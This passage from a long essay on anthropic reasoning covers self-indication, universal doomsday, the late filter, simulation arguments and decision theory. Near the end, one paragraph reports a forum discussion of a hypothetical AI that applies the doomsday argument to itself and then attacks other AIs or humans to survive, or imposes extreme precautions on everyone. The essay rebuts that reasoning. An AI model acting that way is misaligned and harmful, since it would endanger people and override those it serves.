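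Olum answers that the philosopher is right if the two theories were equally likely before anyone counted observers, but he suggests they may not have been. If a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he promises ten million. So your trust in the promise must fall at least as fast as the sum rises. Perhaps we should likewise distrust theories in proportion to the size of the universe they propose.

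Bostrom and Ćirković find the analogy weak. Scientists who value simplicity try to limit the number of independent assumptions, not the amount of matter, and cosmologists readily propose enormous universes. The penalty also applies to a universe's size, not to its number of observers. In their sequel, the two remaining theories agree about the size of the universe, but one of them implies a trillion times as many observers per unit of volume. The philosopher bets that an experiment will favor this theory, and he loses. Because the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, he still gives the other theory a probability of only one in a million, and he is willing to bet again.

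A penalty on the number of observers would block the philosopher's conclusion, but it would also bring back the doomsday argument, which SIA was supposed to avoid. In the two-world example, the penalty would lower the prior of Large from 1/2 to 1/1001. SIA would then raise it to 1/2, and updating on being early would lower it to 1/1001 again.

Defenders of SIA also have to deal with crank theories that posit huge numbers of observers. Olum himself imagines someone who claims that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". Unless the prior of this theory is smaller than one over that number, SIA makes it almost certain. Ćirković complains that SIA would similarly favour 10^99 inhabitants in a planetary system over a billion. Physics is a good reason to give such a crowded system a very low prior, but few people are sure enough of anything to set the prior below 10^-90, as they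 would have to do to offset SIA.

#### Is self-sampling any more modest?

Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, defends SIA by arguing that self-sampling is just as presumptuous. Suppose we discover that a vast alien civilisation, now extinct, once ruled our galaxy. Two equally plausible theories disagree about whether it had a trillion trillion members or a trillion times as many. Someone who samples from all observers without SIA has to be almost certain of the smaller number before anyone does the research, because the larger number would make being human a trillion times less likely. With SIA the odds stay even, since we know we are not among the aliens. A self-sampler can leave the aliens out of the reference class, but needs a reason for doing so.

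Gerig also thinks there is a limit to how much extra people can raise a theory's probability. If the number of possible people is finite, a big enough universe almost certainly contains you, and making it bigger cannot raise your chance of existing. The philosopher can be as confident as he is only if he is sure that there are far more than a trillion trillion possible people and that no other theory, such as one with many parallel universes, already makes his existence likely.

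I think the comparison with the aliens is the better of these two defences. It removes much of self-sampling's apparent advantage over SIA, though it does not make the philosopher's confidence reasonable.

### Why are we not in a civilisation that fills a galaxy?

Small and Large each contain a single civilisation, but Olum's later paper, *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, considers a universe with many. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast and the universe is probably infinite, so it contains civilisations billions of years older than ours. Some of them will have spread across their galaxies.

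He estimates their size from the 10^11 stars in our galaxy. If about 1% have planets suitable for colonies, and each of those 10^9 planets holds 10^10 people, roughly the Earth's present population, a galaxy-wide civilisation has 10^19 people. He supposes that 90% of current civilisations are small like ours and 10% fill a galaxy. Only about one observer in a hundred million would then belong to a small civilisation. That share would be even lower if some civilisations spread over millions of galaxies, or captured most of their stars' energy and so supported a billion times as many people around each star. Unlike the doomsday argument, this calculation uses only people alive now.

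#### Ten ways out

Olum considers ten possible solutions, several of which change how we count. We could give up the assumption that we are typical observers, but he thinks this would undermine science, much as freak observers threaten to do. For example, physicists had not yet found the Higgs particle when he wrote. Even if it were light enough to find easily, some unlucky civilisation would have missed it, and without assuming we are typical, we couldn't dismiss the possibility that we are that civilisation.

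We could also count civilisations instead of people, which would make small ones typical. Olum compares this with an experiment that divides people into equal numbers of 10-person and 1,000-person groups. You would expect to be in a large group, and discussing it with your group would not change that. Counting people from all times makes the problem worse, because large civilisations keep growing.

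We should not exclude large civilisations just because they may have answered this question long ago and stopped asking it. Civilisations that have found the Higgs particle no longer wonder about its mass either, and if we excluded them for that reason, we could learn nothing from our own failure to find it.

The other ways out concern what the universe is like:

- Fewer than one civilisation in a billion might become large, but it is hard to see what would stop all the others.
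- The universe might be finite. If 10% of civilisations grow large, it could then contain no more than about ten civilisations altogether.
- Something we do not know about might make it impossible to colonise the galaxy, or we might live in a simulation with no galaxy outside it.
- We might be a lost colony of a large civilisation. Olum objects that civilisations that stay united would expand faster and have most of the people.
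- Advanced civilisations might consist of a single individual per planet, or of beings too different from us to belong in our reference class. It would take only about one civilisation in a billion that kept individuals like us to bring the problem back.
- Several of these factors might work together. Nine of them, each letting through one civilisation in ten, would leave one in a billion.

Olum thinks the combination is perhaps the most reasonable explanation, though still a stretch. *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World* proposes instead that we could be part of a civilisation that spans the galaxy, and conjectures that advanced civilisations camouflage their planets to hide them from aggressive civilisations.

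#### Improbable observations that favour nothing

Olum says we must reject a theory when its predictions fail at the level of one in a billion. But our position could be very improbable on every hypothesis without favouring any of them, just as drawing a 7 favoured neither urn when both held a million balls.

Suppose the alternative to Olum's 10% is that 20% of civilisations are large. Our chance of being in a small one is about 9 in a billion if 10% are large and about 4 in a billion if 20% are. Being in a small civilisation therefore favours the 10% hypothesis by 9 to 4, which is very weak evidence, even though it is extremely unlikely under both hypotheses.

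An alternative hypothesis is that only one civilisation in a trillion becomes large. Almost everyone would then live in a small civilisation, so our position would favour this hypothesis over the 10% one by about 110 million to 1. Even if it started out a million times less likely, it would end up about 110 times more likely. Olum's figure is therefore a reason to believe that something keeps nearly all civilisations small, if we can find such an explanation with a reasonable prior. Olum cannot find one, but his figure is not a refutation by itself.

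### Universal doomsday

Suppose there are many civilisations and we know that half of them end like Small and half grow like Large. Each contains 100 billion early people, so half of all early people live in civilisations that will grow. The chance that our civilisation will grow is therefore 1/2, and being early does not change it. If we knew that 30% of civilisations grow, the chance would be 30%. In this case the extra people in the large civilisations actually exist, so self-sampling gives these civilisations the additional weight that SIA had to supply when there was only one.

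Leslie conceded that the doomsday argument does not work in a case like this. But Gerig objects that the case assumes we know what fraction of civilisations grow, which is what we want to find out. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin 2006) presents the universal doomsday argument, which holds that being early should make us lower our estimate of that fraction.

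Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out the size of the effect. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that grow and R the number of people in a large civilisation divided by the number in a small one. For every R(f) + (1 − f) people in an average civilisation, measured in units of the small population, one unit is early. The likelihood of being early is therefore:

P(early, given f) = 1 / (1 + f(R − 1))

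With R = 1,000, as in the two-world example, this is 1 if no civilisation grows, about 1/500 if half do, and 1/1,000 if all do.

#### Checking Tomasik's figures

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, half of all civilisations grow, and under the second, there are 1,000 short-lived civilisations for every one that grows.

| Fraction that grow | Credence before | Likelihood of being early | Credence after |
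|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,001 | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |

The chance that our own civilisation will grow is 0.4% × 1/2 plus 99.6% × 1/1001, or about 0.3%, which agrees with his figure of 3 in 1,000. He contrasts this with about 1 in 1,000 for a single civilisation, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the single civilisation started with an even chance of growing, while here the average chance is only about 1/4. A single civilisation that started at 1/4 would end up at about 1 in 3,000, so other civilisations improve our prospects by a factor of about nine, not three.

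His odds of about 6 to 1 against growing assumed that every value of f was equally likely at first. For this uniform prior, Gerig and colleagues derive an exact formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

P(we grow, given that we are early) = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

For R = 1,000 this is 14.4%, or odds of 5.96 to 1 against, so Tomasik's figure is right. The result is much higher than 1 in 1,001 because the prior allows for many fractions between none and all. After the update, there is still about a one-in-three chance that more than 10% of civilisations grow. Our chance also falls very slowly as R increases. If large civilisations have a million times as many people as small ones, it is 7%, and if they have a billion times as many, it is still about 5%. We get the earlier answer of 1 in 1,001 only if we are certain that all civilisations share the same fate.

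#### How much depends on the prior

The prior matters a great deal, though. Suppose a civilisation has to survive several independent threats, and for each threat every survival rate is equally likely at first. With R = 1,000, the formula for several threats gives:

| Threats | Chance of growing before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 25% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.4% |

Gerig and colleagues also consider a case in which half of all civilisations survive each threat but nobody knows how many threats there are. Both of the priors they try for that number give our civilisation about a 40% chance of growing before we take our position into account. (The paper prints about 80%, but its own formulas give half that.) Taking our position into account lowers the chance to about 2% with the prior that makes large numbers of threats extremely unlikely. With the prior that makes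 them only moderately unlikely, and R at a billion, the chance falls to about 4 in a million.

Finding ourselves early greatly increases our credence in any hypothesis on which almost no civilisation grows. If you gave a prior of even one in a million to the hypothesis that only a billionth of civilisations grow, your final credence that ours will grow could not be more than about one in a thousand. Our estimate of our prospects therefore depends mostly on how likely we thought the worst possibilities were to begin with, and we have hardly any evidence about those.

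Gerig criticises the calculation by Knobe and colleagues because it applies Bayes' rule directly to the fraction of short-lived civilisations. It starts with the probability that a randomly chosen civilisation is short-lived, then uses the likelihood of our birth rank if ours is short-lived. It should instead update our credence in different theories about the fraction, as the later paper does. If we initially estimate the fraction at one half, the direct method gives odds of 1,000 to 1 against our civilisation growing, however uncertain we were about that estimate.

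Their argument still usefully distinguishes dangers that threaten only us from those that threaten civilisations everywhere. Being early is no reason to think an asteroid is more likely to be heading for Earth, since that would threaten only us. But it is evidence that solar systems generally have more asteroids than we realise, which would endanger civilisations everywhere. Similarly, we should worry more that exploding stars are deadlier than we believe, but not that one particular star will explode.

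SIA also cancels the universal doomsday argument. A universe in which a fraction f of civilisations grows contains 1 + f(R − 1) times as many people as one with the same number of civilisations where none grows. SIA favours the first universe by this factor, which exactly offsets the evidence against it from our being early. With the uniform prior, SIA raises our chance of growing from 14.4% back to 50%. Gerig and colleagues disagree about whether to accept SIA, and their results show what follows without it.

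### Why SIA predicts a late obstacle

The cancellation works only if the competing worlds contain equally many people in our position. SIA does not weight worlds by how many people come after us, but it gives much more weight to worlds with many civilisations at our stage. Katja Grace has argued that this weighting, combined with the fact that we see no civilisation spreading across the stars, leads back to a pessimistic conclusion.

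Something must explain the empty sky. Either civilisations like ours rarely arise, or they often arise and rarely expand. Consider a region of space with two equally likely explanations:

| | Early obstacle | Late obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 10 | 10,000 |
| Fraction of these that expand | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Civilisations that expand | 1 | 1 |

Both explanations predict equally few expanding civilisations, so looking at the sky does not help us choose between them. But the late obstacle leaves 1,000 times as many people in our position, so SIA favours it by 1,000 to 1. Weighting the two explanations equally would give us about a 5% chance of expanding, while weighting them by SIA lowers that to 2 in 10,010, or about 0.02%.

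Self-sampling from all observers also favours the late obstacle. If the expanding civilisation has 1,000 times as many people as the others, about 1% of all observers are early when the obstacle comes early and about 91% when it comes late, a ratio of about 92 to 1 in favour of the late obstacle.

The argument depends on how we explain the empty sky. If expanding civilisations exist but we cannot see them, or they are too far away to have reached us, we can explain it without an obstacle that stops nearly every civilisation. The size of the probability shift also depends on the prior. Someone with strong biological evidence that intelligent life hardly ever evolves would give the late obstacle a low prior, although SIA would outweigh any such evidence weaker than 1,000 to 1.

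### When every world has infinitely many observers

SIA has a deeper problem if the universe may be infinite. A world with infinitely many observers gets infinitely more weight than any finite one, so even a one-in-a-billion prior for an infinite universe becomes certainty. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, concluded that if an infinite universe is possible at all, SIA makes it certain before we look at any evidence. Robin Hanson replied that this requires a prior above zero, and that something can be possible yet have zero probability. That is true, but it would be odd to give a prior of zero to an idea that many cosmologists accept.

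Once we are sure that the universe is infinite, we can no longer use the total number of observers to compare theories, because, as Ćirković points out, every remaining theory has infinitely many. He suggests comparing the number of observers in a given volume of space instead, which also lets us compare finite universes with infinite ones. A universe full of civilisations like Large then still gets 1,000 times the weight of an otherwise identical one full of civilisations like Small, and the cancellation still occurs. The Presumptuous Philosopher problem also remains, since the theories in the sequel differed only in how densely observers fill space.

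Gerig's version of SIA gives a different answer because it depends on your chance of existing rather than the density of observers. If the number of possible people is finite, a universe with enough civilisations is practically certain to contain you, whether they are all like Small or all like Large. Your existence is then no evidence for either, but being early still counts against Large by 1,000 to 1. If Small and Large were the only possibilities and equally likely at first, the credence in Large would fall to 1/1001.

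## Whether we could be in the far future without knowing it

The puzzle is that we seem to live early, and so far we have assumed that we really do. But a large future might contain many people whose experiences also suggest that they live in the early twenty-first century. If so, we could be among them, and nothing in our surroundings would show it.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

The best-known version of this idea is in Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He imagines a technologically mature, or "posthuman", civilisation running detailed computer simulations of its ancestors. He assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to the individual synapses. The people in these simulations would then be observers like us.

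Bostrom estimates that simulating the minds of everyone who has lived so far would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. His inputs of 100 billion people, 50 years each and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second give about ten times as much. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, so even the corrected maximum would take only about 15 millionths of a second. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the simulators need to include only what people would notice. They could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, simplify distant stars, and edit the memory of anybody who spotted a mistake.

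Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, q the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and n the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. Each civilisation has one original history and, on average, p × q × n simulated ones, so among people with experiences like ours:

Fraction who are simulated = (p × q × n) / (p × q × n + 1)

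Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, and only one in a thousand of those is interested, but each interested one runs a billion simulations. The product is then 1,000, and 99.9% of people like us are simulated. Since n could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of these must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
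3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The first does not require extinction, since a civilisation could also stagnate or collapse. Bostrom suggests dividing our credence roughly evenly among the three. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a later paper in which he puts the chance that we live in a simulation at around 20%.

The formula wrongly assumes, as Bostrom later acknowledged, that civilisations that run simulations had as many early people as those that do not. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, gives an example with two civilisations. One has 10 early people and runs 1,000 simulations of them, while the other has a billion early people and runs none. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 500/501, but the correct fraction is about one in 100,000. This error does not affect the comparison between Small and Large, because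 both contain the same 100 billion early people.

### What the indifference principle assumes

Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle" to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to your credence that you are. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing about your own experiences suggests that you are more or less likely than the others to be simulated, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects. If 30% of the population has the sequence and you have not been tested, you should be 30% confident that you have it, even though the people who have it differ from you in many other ways.

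Bostrom's principle assumes much less than the doomsday argument. It divides your credence only among people you might be, given what you know, whereas the doomsday argument also counts people who can see that they live in the distant future. Bostrom's principle also applies only once you know what fraction of the people you might be are simulated, so it does not make a world with many simulations any more or less probable than a world with none.

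One can therefore accept the principle and reject the doomsday argument. Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, thinks the two arguments differ enough for the simulation argument to succeed and the doomsday argument to fail. Richmond defends nearly the opposite view in *Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments*, and thinks people sympathetic to doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion.

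Even the limited principle is disputed. Weatherson objects in *Are You a Sim?* that specific information about yourself should guide your credence more than general proportions do. Perhaps seeing your hands tells you that you have real, unsimulated hands, which would give you information that the simulated people lack. Bostrom answers that such evidence loses its force once you learn that most people who seem to see real hands are simulated, and Carlsmith finds this plausible. Similarly, you can normally be confident that you are not a brain in a vat, but not if you learn that aliens put most people's brains in vats last night.

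### A hundred simulated copies of each early person

Suppose Large contains 100 simulated copies of each early person, in addition to its 99,900 billion later people. That adds 10,000 billion copies and brings Large's total to 110,000 billion, while Small stays the same.

For each early person in Small, there is one original in Large and 100 copies. The two worlds have equal priors, so if we weight each of these 102 people equally, the chance of being simulated is 100/102, or about 98%. But this goes beyond Bostrom's principle, which says only that *if* Large is true, the chance of being a copy is 100/101. Weighting people equally across both worlds also favours Large by 101 to 1 because it has more people like us, as SIA does. Self-sampling gives other answers:

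| Method | In Small | Original in Large | Simulated in Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each person like us | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| Self-sampling from people like us | 50.0% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| Self-sampling from everyone | 91.6% | 0.1% | 8.3% |

Depending on the method we use, the chance that we are simulated ranges from 8% to 98%, but the chance that we are originals in Large is never more than about 1%. So we are very unlikely to be early people with a future full of simulations ahead of us.

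*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2021) explains where the 98% comes from. If you assume that you are not simulated, you can work out how many simulated people to expect for each unsimulated one. The odds that you are simulated must be at least that number to 1. In Thomas's example, someone who makes this assumption thinks there is a 10% chance of 100 simulated people per unsimulated one, and a 90% chance of none. The expected number is 10, so the odds are at least 10 to 1. If the 10% were 50%, the odds would be at least 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

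The prior of one half therefore has to be your credence in Large *given that you are not simulated*. If you self-sample from people like us, that credence is only 1/102, because almost everyone like us in Large is a copy.

Carlsmith shows how strange the result can be with a case in which all the evidence suggests that nobody will ever run a simulation. Humanity has sworn not to, brains seem impossible to simulate, and an asteroid is about to hit Earth. Excellent forecasters, who assume that we are not simulated, still give a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will run a billion billion simulations of this period. The expected number of simulations is then a billion, so by Thomas's reasoning we are almost certainly in one of them. Carlsmith accepts the mathematics but thinks we can reject the forecasters' figure, because they reached it without considering the simulation argument.

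Living in somebody else's large future would not mean that we have one of our own ahead of us. Bostrom points out that simulating a posthuman civilisation might be too expensive, so the simulators might stop before we became one. (What we should do if we share our choices with simulated copies is a separate question, about policies.)

### Why are we not ordinary inhabitants of the future?

Even with all those copies, about 91% of the people in Large are ordinary later people, who know that they live in a large future. The simulations raise the share of people in Large with experiences like ours from 0.1% to about 9%, but they do not explain why we are not among the other 91%. Self-sampling from everyone therefore still favours Small by about 11 to 1.

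Removing the difficulty would require many more simulations. With 10,000 copies of each early person, the copies would outnumber the ordinary later people by ten to one, and being like us would be normal. Carlsmith thinks it more plausible that the later people would outnumber the copies, because an advanced civilisation would probably spend most of its resources on its own citizens. If so, self-sampling from everyone counts heavily against such a civilisation, even if it runs simulations.

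If we use Bostrom's narrower reference class, which leaves out the ordinary inhabitants, being early is not evidence against Large, so we don't need the simulations to reconcile the two.

### Would a utopia simulate lives like ours?

A utopia might refuse to create lives like ours because many of them contain terrible suffering. Bostrom doubts that ancestor simulations would be rare even if all advanced civilisations came to see them as wrong, because the civilisations would also need an effective way to stop anybody who disagreed. He is also not sure that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to think it is good that ours exists.

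Bostrom doubts that nearly every posthuman civilisation would refuse to simulate us. A utopia's refusal is easier to believe, since its people could use the same computers to create much happier lives. They might also have little reason to simulate us. Bostrom suggests that posthumans might learn nothing of scientific value from it, and might find direct brain stimulation a more efficient source of pleasure than any entertainment. He also mentions the far-fetched possibility that all suffering is a false memory implanted by the simulators, but you can take this seriously only when you are not suffering.

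If we live in a simulation, our suffering is some evidence that the simulators are not utopians. The essay *Our Reality* (2025) proposes that they are a single artificial superintelligence that does not care about anyone's welfare. It wants to know what rivals it may meet as it expands through space, so it simulates many species that are about to build superintelligences of their own. This would explain both the suffering and why we seem to live just before such an important event. The essay also gives reasons for doubt, such as that the superintelligence might predict its rivals without simulations, or with simulations that contain no conscious beings. A commenter supports this doubt by noting that engineers do not simulate cars molecule by molecule. If the proposal is right, we live in the far future but not in a utopia.

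### What could simulated people know about computers?

Bostrom's argument that simulations would be easy to run relies on what we have learned about brains, physics and computers. If we live in a simulation, we learned this from a simulated world, and the computer running it may be in a very different world.

Carlsmith distinguishes two objections, one of which is that Bostrom is selectively sceptical. Our evidence that the stars are real seems at least as good as our evidence about what a planet-sized computer could do. But Bostrom's simulations need relatively little computing power partly because they leave out most of the detail of things like stars, so he asks us to doubt the stars while trusting the estimate of computing power.

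The other is that the argument undermines itself. Suppose you are 99% sure of Bostrom's claims about computing and give yourself a one-in-three chance of being simulated if they are true. Even if you are certain to be simulated in the remaining 1% of cases, then if you are simulated, the claims are about 97% likely to be true of the simulators' world, which is very high confidence to have about a world you have never seen.

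Carlsmith thinks there may be answers to both objections, but he prefers a version of the argument that does not need the claims about computing. He supposes only that nearly everyone with experiences broadly like yours is simulated. The details of your own experience, such as which books are on your shelf, are no more likely for an original than for a simulated person. So if such a world is real, you are almost certainly simulated. In the two-world example, at most 1/101 of your credence in Large can go to being an original.

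Carlsmith supports this with a thought experiment. You are a scientist in a white room, about to press a button. A sign says that if you are unsimulated, the button will create a billion simulated people with exactly your experiences, each facing the same button and sign. If you are simulated, it will do nothing. Carlsmith would not be comfortable believing that he was the unsimulated scientist and was about to create the others. Now suppose the scanner that copies your experiences cannot reproduce the random specks of light in your visual field. It would be odd if this made you confident that you were unsimulated, and odder still if you lost that confidence on finding a note that said a student had fixed the scanner. So the simulated people do not have to be exact copies for the argument to work. Carlsmith suspects they do not even have to be human, and that the argument also covers simulated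 squid people who think they live early in their own civilisation's history, though he admits this is counterintuitive.

This version avoids the objections, but it does not establish how probable Large and its copies are. We could conclude either that we are probably simulated or that hardly anyone will ever run such simulations. Carlsmith leaves the choice open, though he worries that the second conclusion can be dogmatic, like deciding that the button must be broken because otherwise you would probably be simulated. The 98% therefore still depends on the prior of one half, and justifying that prior would require evidence about what future civilisations can compute.

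### Remembered pasts and early-weighted measures

Karlin argues in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* that only surviving worlds remember or simulate their history. Most observer-moments like ours would then belong to the pasts of surviving worlds, either as originals or as reconstructions, so our world will probably survive too. Karlin also suggests that a war or a pandemic may delay dangerous AI long enough to save us.

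Ordinary memories do not add to the number of moments like ours, because a person in the far future who remembers our century is having a far-future experience. Only a reconstruction vivid enough to have its own experience of living now would add to that number. Karlin relies on the strong self-sampling assumption, but neither form of self-sampling in the table raises the credence in Large above one half. The optimistic conclusion requires either something like SIA or a reality in which the surviving and doomed worlds all exist.

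Another approach is to give early observers more weight. *Why Now?*, an essay by Stafiniak and the AI model Claude, treats the universe as a computation that grows more complex as it runs. They argue that observers have to do more work to keep a coherent picture of more complex surroundings, so moments in simpler, earlier surroundings should count for more. We should then expect to be early. Simulated people count for less, because their surroundings include the complex civilisation that simulates them.

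The size of the effect matters a lot. In the original version of Large, without copies, each early person would need 999 times the weight of a later person for early people to have half the total weight. If each simulated copy had a hundredth of an original's weight, the chance of being simulated would fall from 98% to about 33%. The essay gives a reason for the direction of the weighting but no way to calculate its size. The reason is also doubtful. If observers form more easily in simple surroundings, we should expect more of them there. But Large already fixes how many people live early and late, so it is not clear why each early person should count for more.

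## What the evidence does to a plan when the agent updates on it

An updating agent first conditions its credences on everything it observes, including its own place in history, and then chooses the act that looks best. Suppose the early people are updating agents who accept self-sampling, with everyone who ever lives as the reference class, and want to maximize the total welfare of all people. We can return to the original two worlds, without the simulated copies.

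### Plan A needs 500 times the benefit

Plan A costs each early person 1 unit of welfare and, if Large is true, gives each later person b units. It is worth carrying out if the expected gain is greater than the cost:

P(Large) × 99,900 billion × b > 100 billion

With a prior of 1/2 for Large, the plan is worthwhile only if b exceeds 200/99,900, or about 0.002. The doomsday argument lowers P(Large) to 1/1001, which raises the threshold to 100,100/99,900, or about 1.002. Early people who update this way should therefore reject a plan that takes one unit from each of them and gives half a unit to each later person, even though Large has 999 later people for each early one.

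Making Large even larger barely changes the threshold for an agent that updates, because its credence in Large falls as fast as the number of beneficiaries rises. If Large had a million times as many people as Small, the threshold would still be about 1 with the update, but would fall to about two millionths without it. If the prior odds are even, the updating agent treats any large future as if it held about one later person for each early one.

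### Plan B looks 800 times less effective

Conditioning on being early changes both of Plan B's figures, the 10% chance of Large without the plan and the 11% chance with it:

Without the plan: (0.10 × 1/1000) / (0.10 × 1/1000 + 0.90) ≈ 0.0111%

With the plan: (0.11 × 1/1000) / (0.11 × 1/1000 + 0.89) ≈ 0.0124%

After the update, the increase is about 0.00125 percentage points instead of 1, so the plan looks about 800 times less effective. The expected number of extra people falls from 999 billion to about 1.25 billion. If all lives are equally good, the plan is now worth at most about an eightieth of each early person's life. Without the update, it would have been worth about ten whole lives per early person.

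The same calculation works for other sizes of Large:

| People in Large, compared with Small | Increase after updating | Extra people expected without updating | Extra people expected after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 0.12 points | 9 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 1,000 times as many | 0.00125 points | 999 billion | 1.25 billion |
| 1 million times as many | 0.00000125 points | 1 million billion | 1.25 billion |

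Tomasik concludes on Reducing Suffering that, in general, the more observer-moments an action would add, the less likely it is to work. Actions that would reduce the number of future observer-moments have decent prospects, although any one of them may fail.

The discount also depends on how confident the early people initially are of Large. If they began 98% confident and could raise this to 99%, conditioning on being early would turn these figures into 4.7% and 9.0%. The plan would then appear to raise the chance of Large by 4.3 points instead of one. This is because it halves the chance of Small, which holds nearly all the probability after the update.

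### Controlling chance events by deciding to have descendants

If a large future is improbable, so is any event that would reliably lead to one. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom shows that this has strange consequences when people can choose which events would lead to a large future.

Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. On ordinary evidence, the chance that she will become pregnant if they sleep together is about one half. A serpent points out that if Eve has a child, they will be the first two of billions of people, which is extremely unlikely, whereas without a child they are certain to be the first two. If they reason by self-sampling, they conclude that the risk of pregnancy is less than one in a billion, even if they have excellent statistics about human reproduction.

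In the next case, they have a certain way to conceive. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in 10,000. But without a deer there will be billions of people, and being among the first two would be about a billion times less likely. The odds in favour of the deer are therefore about 100,000 to 1, so Adam can wait for it instead of hunting. Eve can apparently also influence the past. After Adam has shuffled a pack of cards, they resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top, and they can then be almost certain that it is.

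We could conceivably do something similar. Extending the supernova case that Olum used against self-sampling, Bostrom imagines an all-powerful world government in 2100, called UN++, which learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts threatens human settlements. Each burst has a 90% chance of happening. For each one that happens, UN++ resolves to build enough space colonies to multiply the total human population by some large factor. Under self-sampling, if the factor is 1,000, the chance of each burst falls to about 0.9%. With ten independent bursts, the chance that none happens rises from one in ten billion to about 91%.

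### Is Adam a magician?

Bostrom defends self-sampling by arguing that Adam has good reason to expect a deer, but that this does not mean a deer will come. An outside observer who knew all the same general facts, but was not one of the first two humans, would still give the deer a chance of one in 10,000. If a real Adam had tried the plan, almost certainly no deer would have limped past, because the most similar possible history in which he tries it has the same laws of nature and the same deer in the same places. Adam can follow this reasoning but cannot accept its conclusion, because he does not know, as we do, that many people lived after him.

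Adam's resolution is evidence that a deer will come, but it does not make one come, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain without causing it. Likewise, we may have the power to set up a government like UN++, and its adopting the plan may be strong evidence that the bursts will not happen, but this does not imply that we can prevent them. Self-sampling also makes it extremely unlikely that we will ever be in this situation, since it would require either a series of astonishing coincidences or our being among the first few of an enormous number of people.

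Adam will probably be wrong, but Bostrom does not count this against self-sampling, because any probabilistic method misleads people in unusual circumstances. In his Dungeon example, the ten prisoners in red cells lose their bets while the other ninety win. He admits that the comparison is less clear when the number of people is uncertain, and the two-world example shows why. If we ran history many times, with a fair coin deciding between Small and Large, half of the early people would live in Large, yet every early person would be 99.9% sure of Small. The later people in Large would know which world they were in, but they could not help the early people decide about Plan A.

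Bostrom still finds some of the consequences "deeply counterintuitive", including the advice to Eve that she need not worry about pregnancy. Another concerns Quantum Joe, so far the only observer in the universe. He has a device that produces a digit from 0 to 9, each with an objective chance of 10%, and a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him unless the digit is 0. By self-sampling, Joe should be about 99.9% sure of a 0. Philosophers usually hold that your credence should match a known objective chance unless you have special information about the outcome. Bostrom thinks Joe's place among all observers is such information, so there is no contradiction, even though Joe's credence differs from the 10% chance given by quantum physics.

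Bostrom's solution is to let the reference class vary, so that Adam and Joe need not count everyone who might come after them. He has no further argument against someone willing to accept all these consequences. If the reference class excludes all later people, the threshold for Plan A returns to 0.002 and Plan B has its full effect. If it includes one later person in a hundred, the threshold for Plan A is about 0.012.

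### Does Plan B cause Large or only indicate it?

The distinction between evidence and causes also affects Plan B. We got the factor of 800 by comparing the probability of Large if the early people carry out the plan with its probability if they do not. Evidential decision theory uses this comparison because it evaluates an act by what you would expect to be true if you learned that you had done it, whereas causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause.

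Suppose there is a 10% chance that Large will happen whatever the early people do, a 1% chance that it will happen only if they carry out the plan, and an 89% chance that it will not happen either way. If they are sure they will not carry out the plan, the future is small in the 1% case, so being early is no evidence against that case. Its probability rises to 1.1%, and by causal standards the plan looks fully effective. If they are sure they will carry it out, the future is large in that case, and its probability falls to about 0.001%.

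An early person who follows causal decision theory may therefore be unable to settle on a decision. If they expect to refuse, the plan looks very valuable, so they have reason to carry it out. Once they expect to carry it out, it looks almost useless, so they should refuse if it requires a substantial sacrifice. Plan A avoids this problem because it does not change how many people there will be.

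Bostrom finds a different problem for UN++. Under non-causal theories, it should adopt the plan if the bursts are bad enough. Under causal theories, it should not, unless a long enough series of coincidences would itself count as causation. In that case, UN++ should do whatever it initially guesses it will do, because expecting to adopt the plan gives it reason to think it can prevent the bursts, and expecting not to gives it reason to think it cannot.

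A 2025 forum discussion considered an artificial agent that applies the doomsday argument to itself. If it sees itself as a random draw from all the AIs that will ever exist, it should give only even odds that the total will ever reach twice the number so far. While the number of AIs is growing exponentially, it would then expect them to die out within a few doublings. The worry was that an agent with a drive to survive might attack other AIs or humans, and that one that wanted to help might impose extreme precautions on everyone. The post put the added risk of catastrophe at roughly 0.1%, a guess it said could be wrong by orders of magnitude. One commenter objected that the first AI would know it was the first, so its position would not be random. Attacking rivals for this reason would also be the mistake that Bostrom warns against. The agent's early position is less surprising if few AIs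 ever exist, but preventing others from existing does not by itself help it survive.

### Can higher stakes make up for a lower probability?

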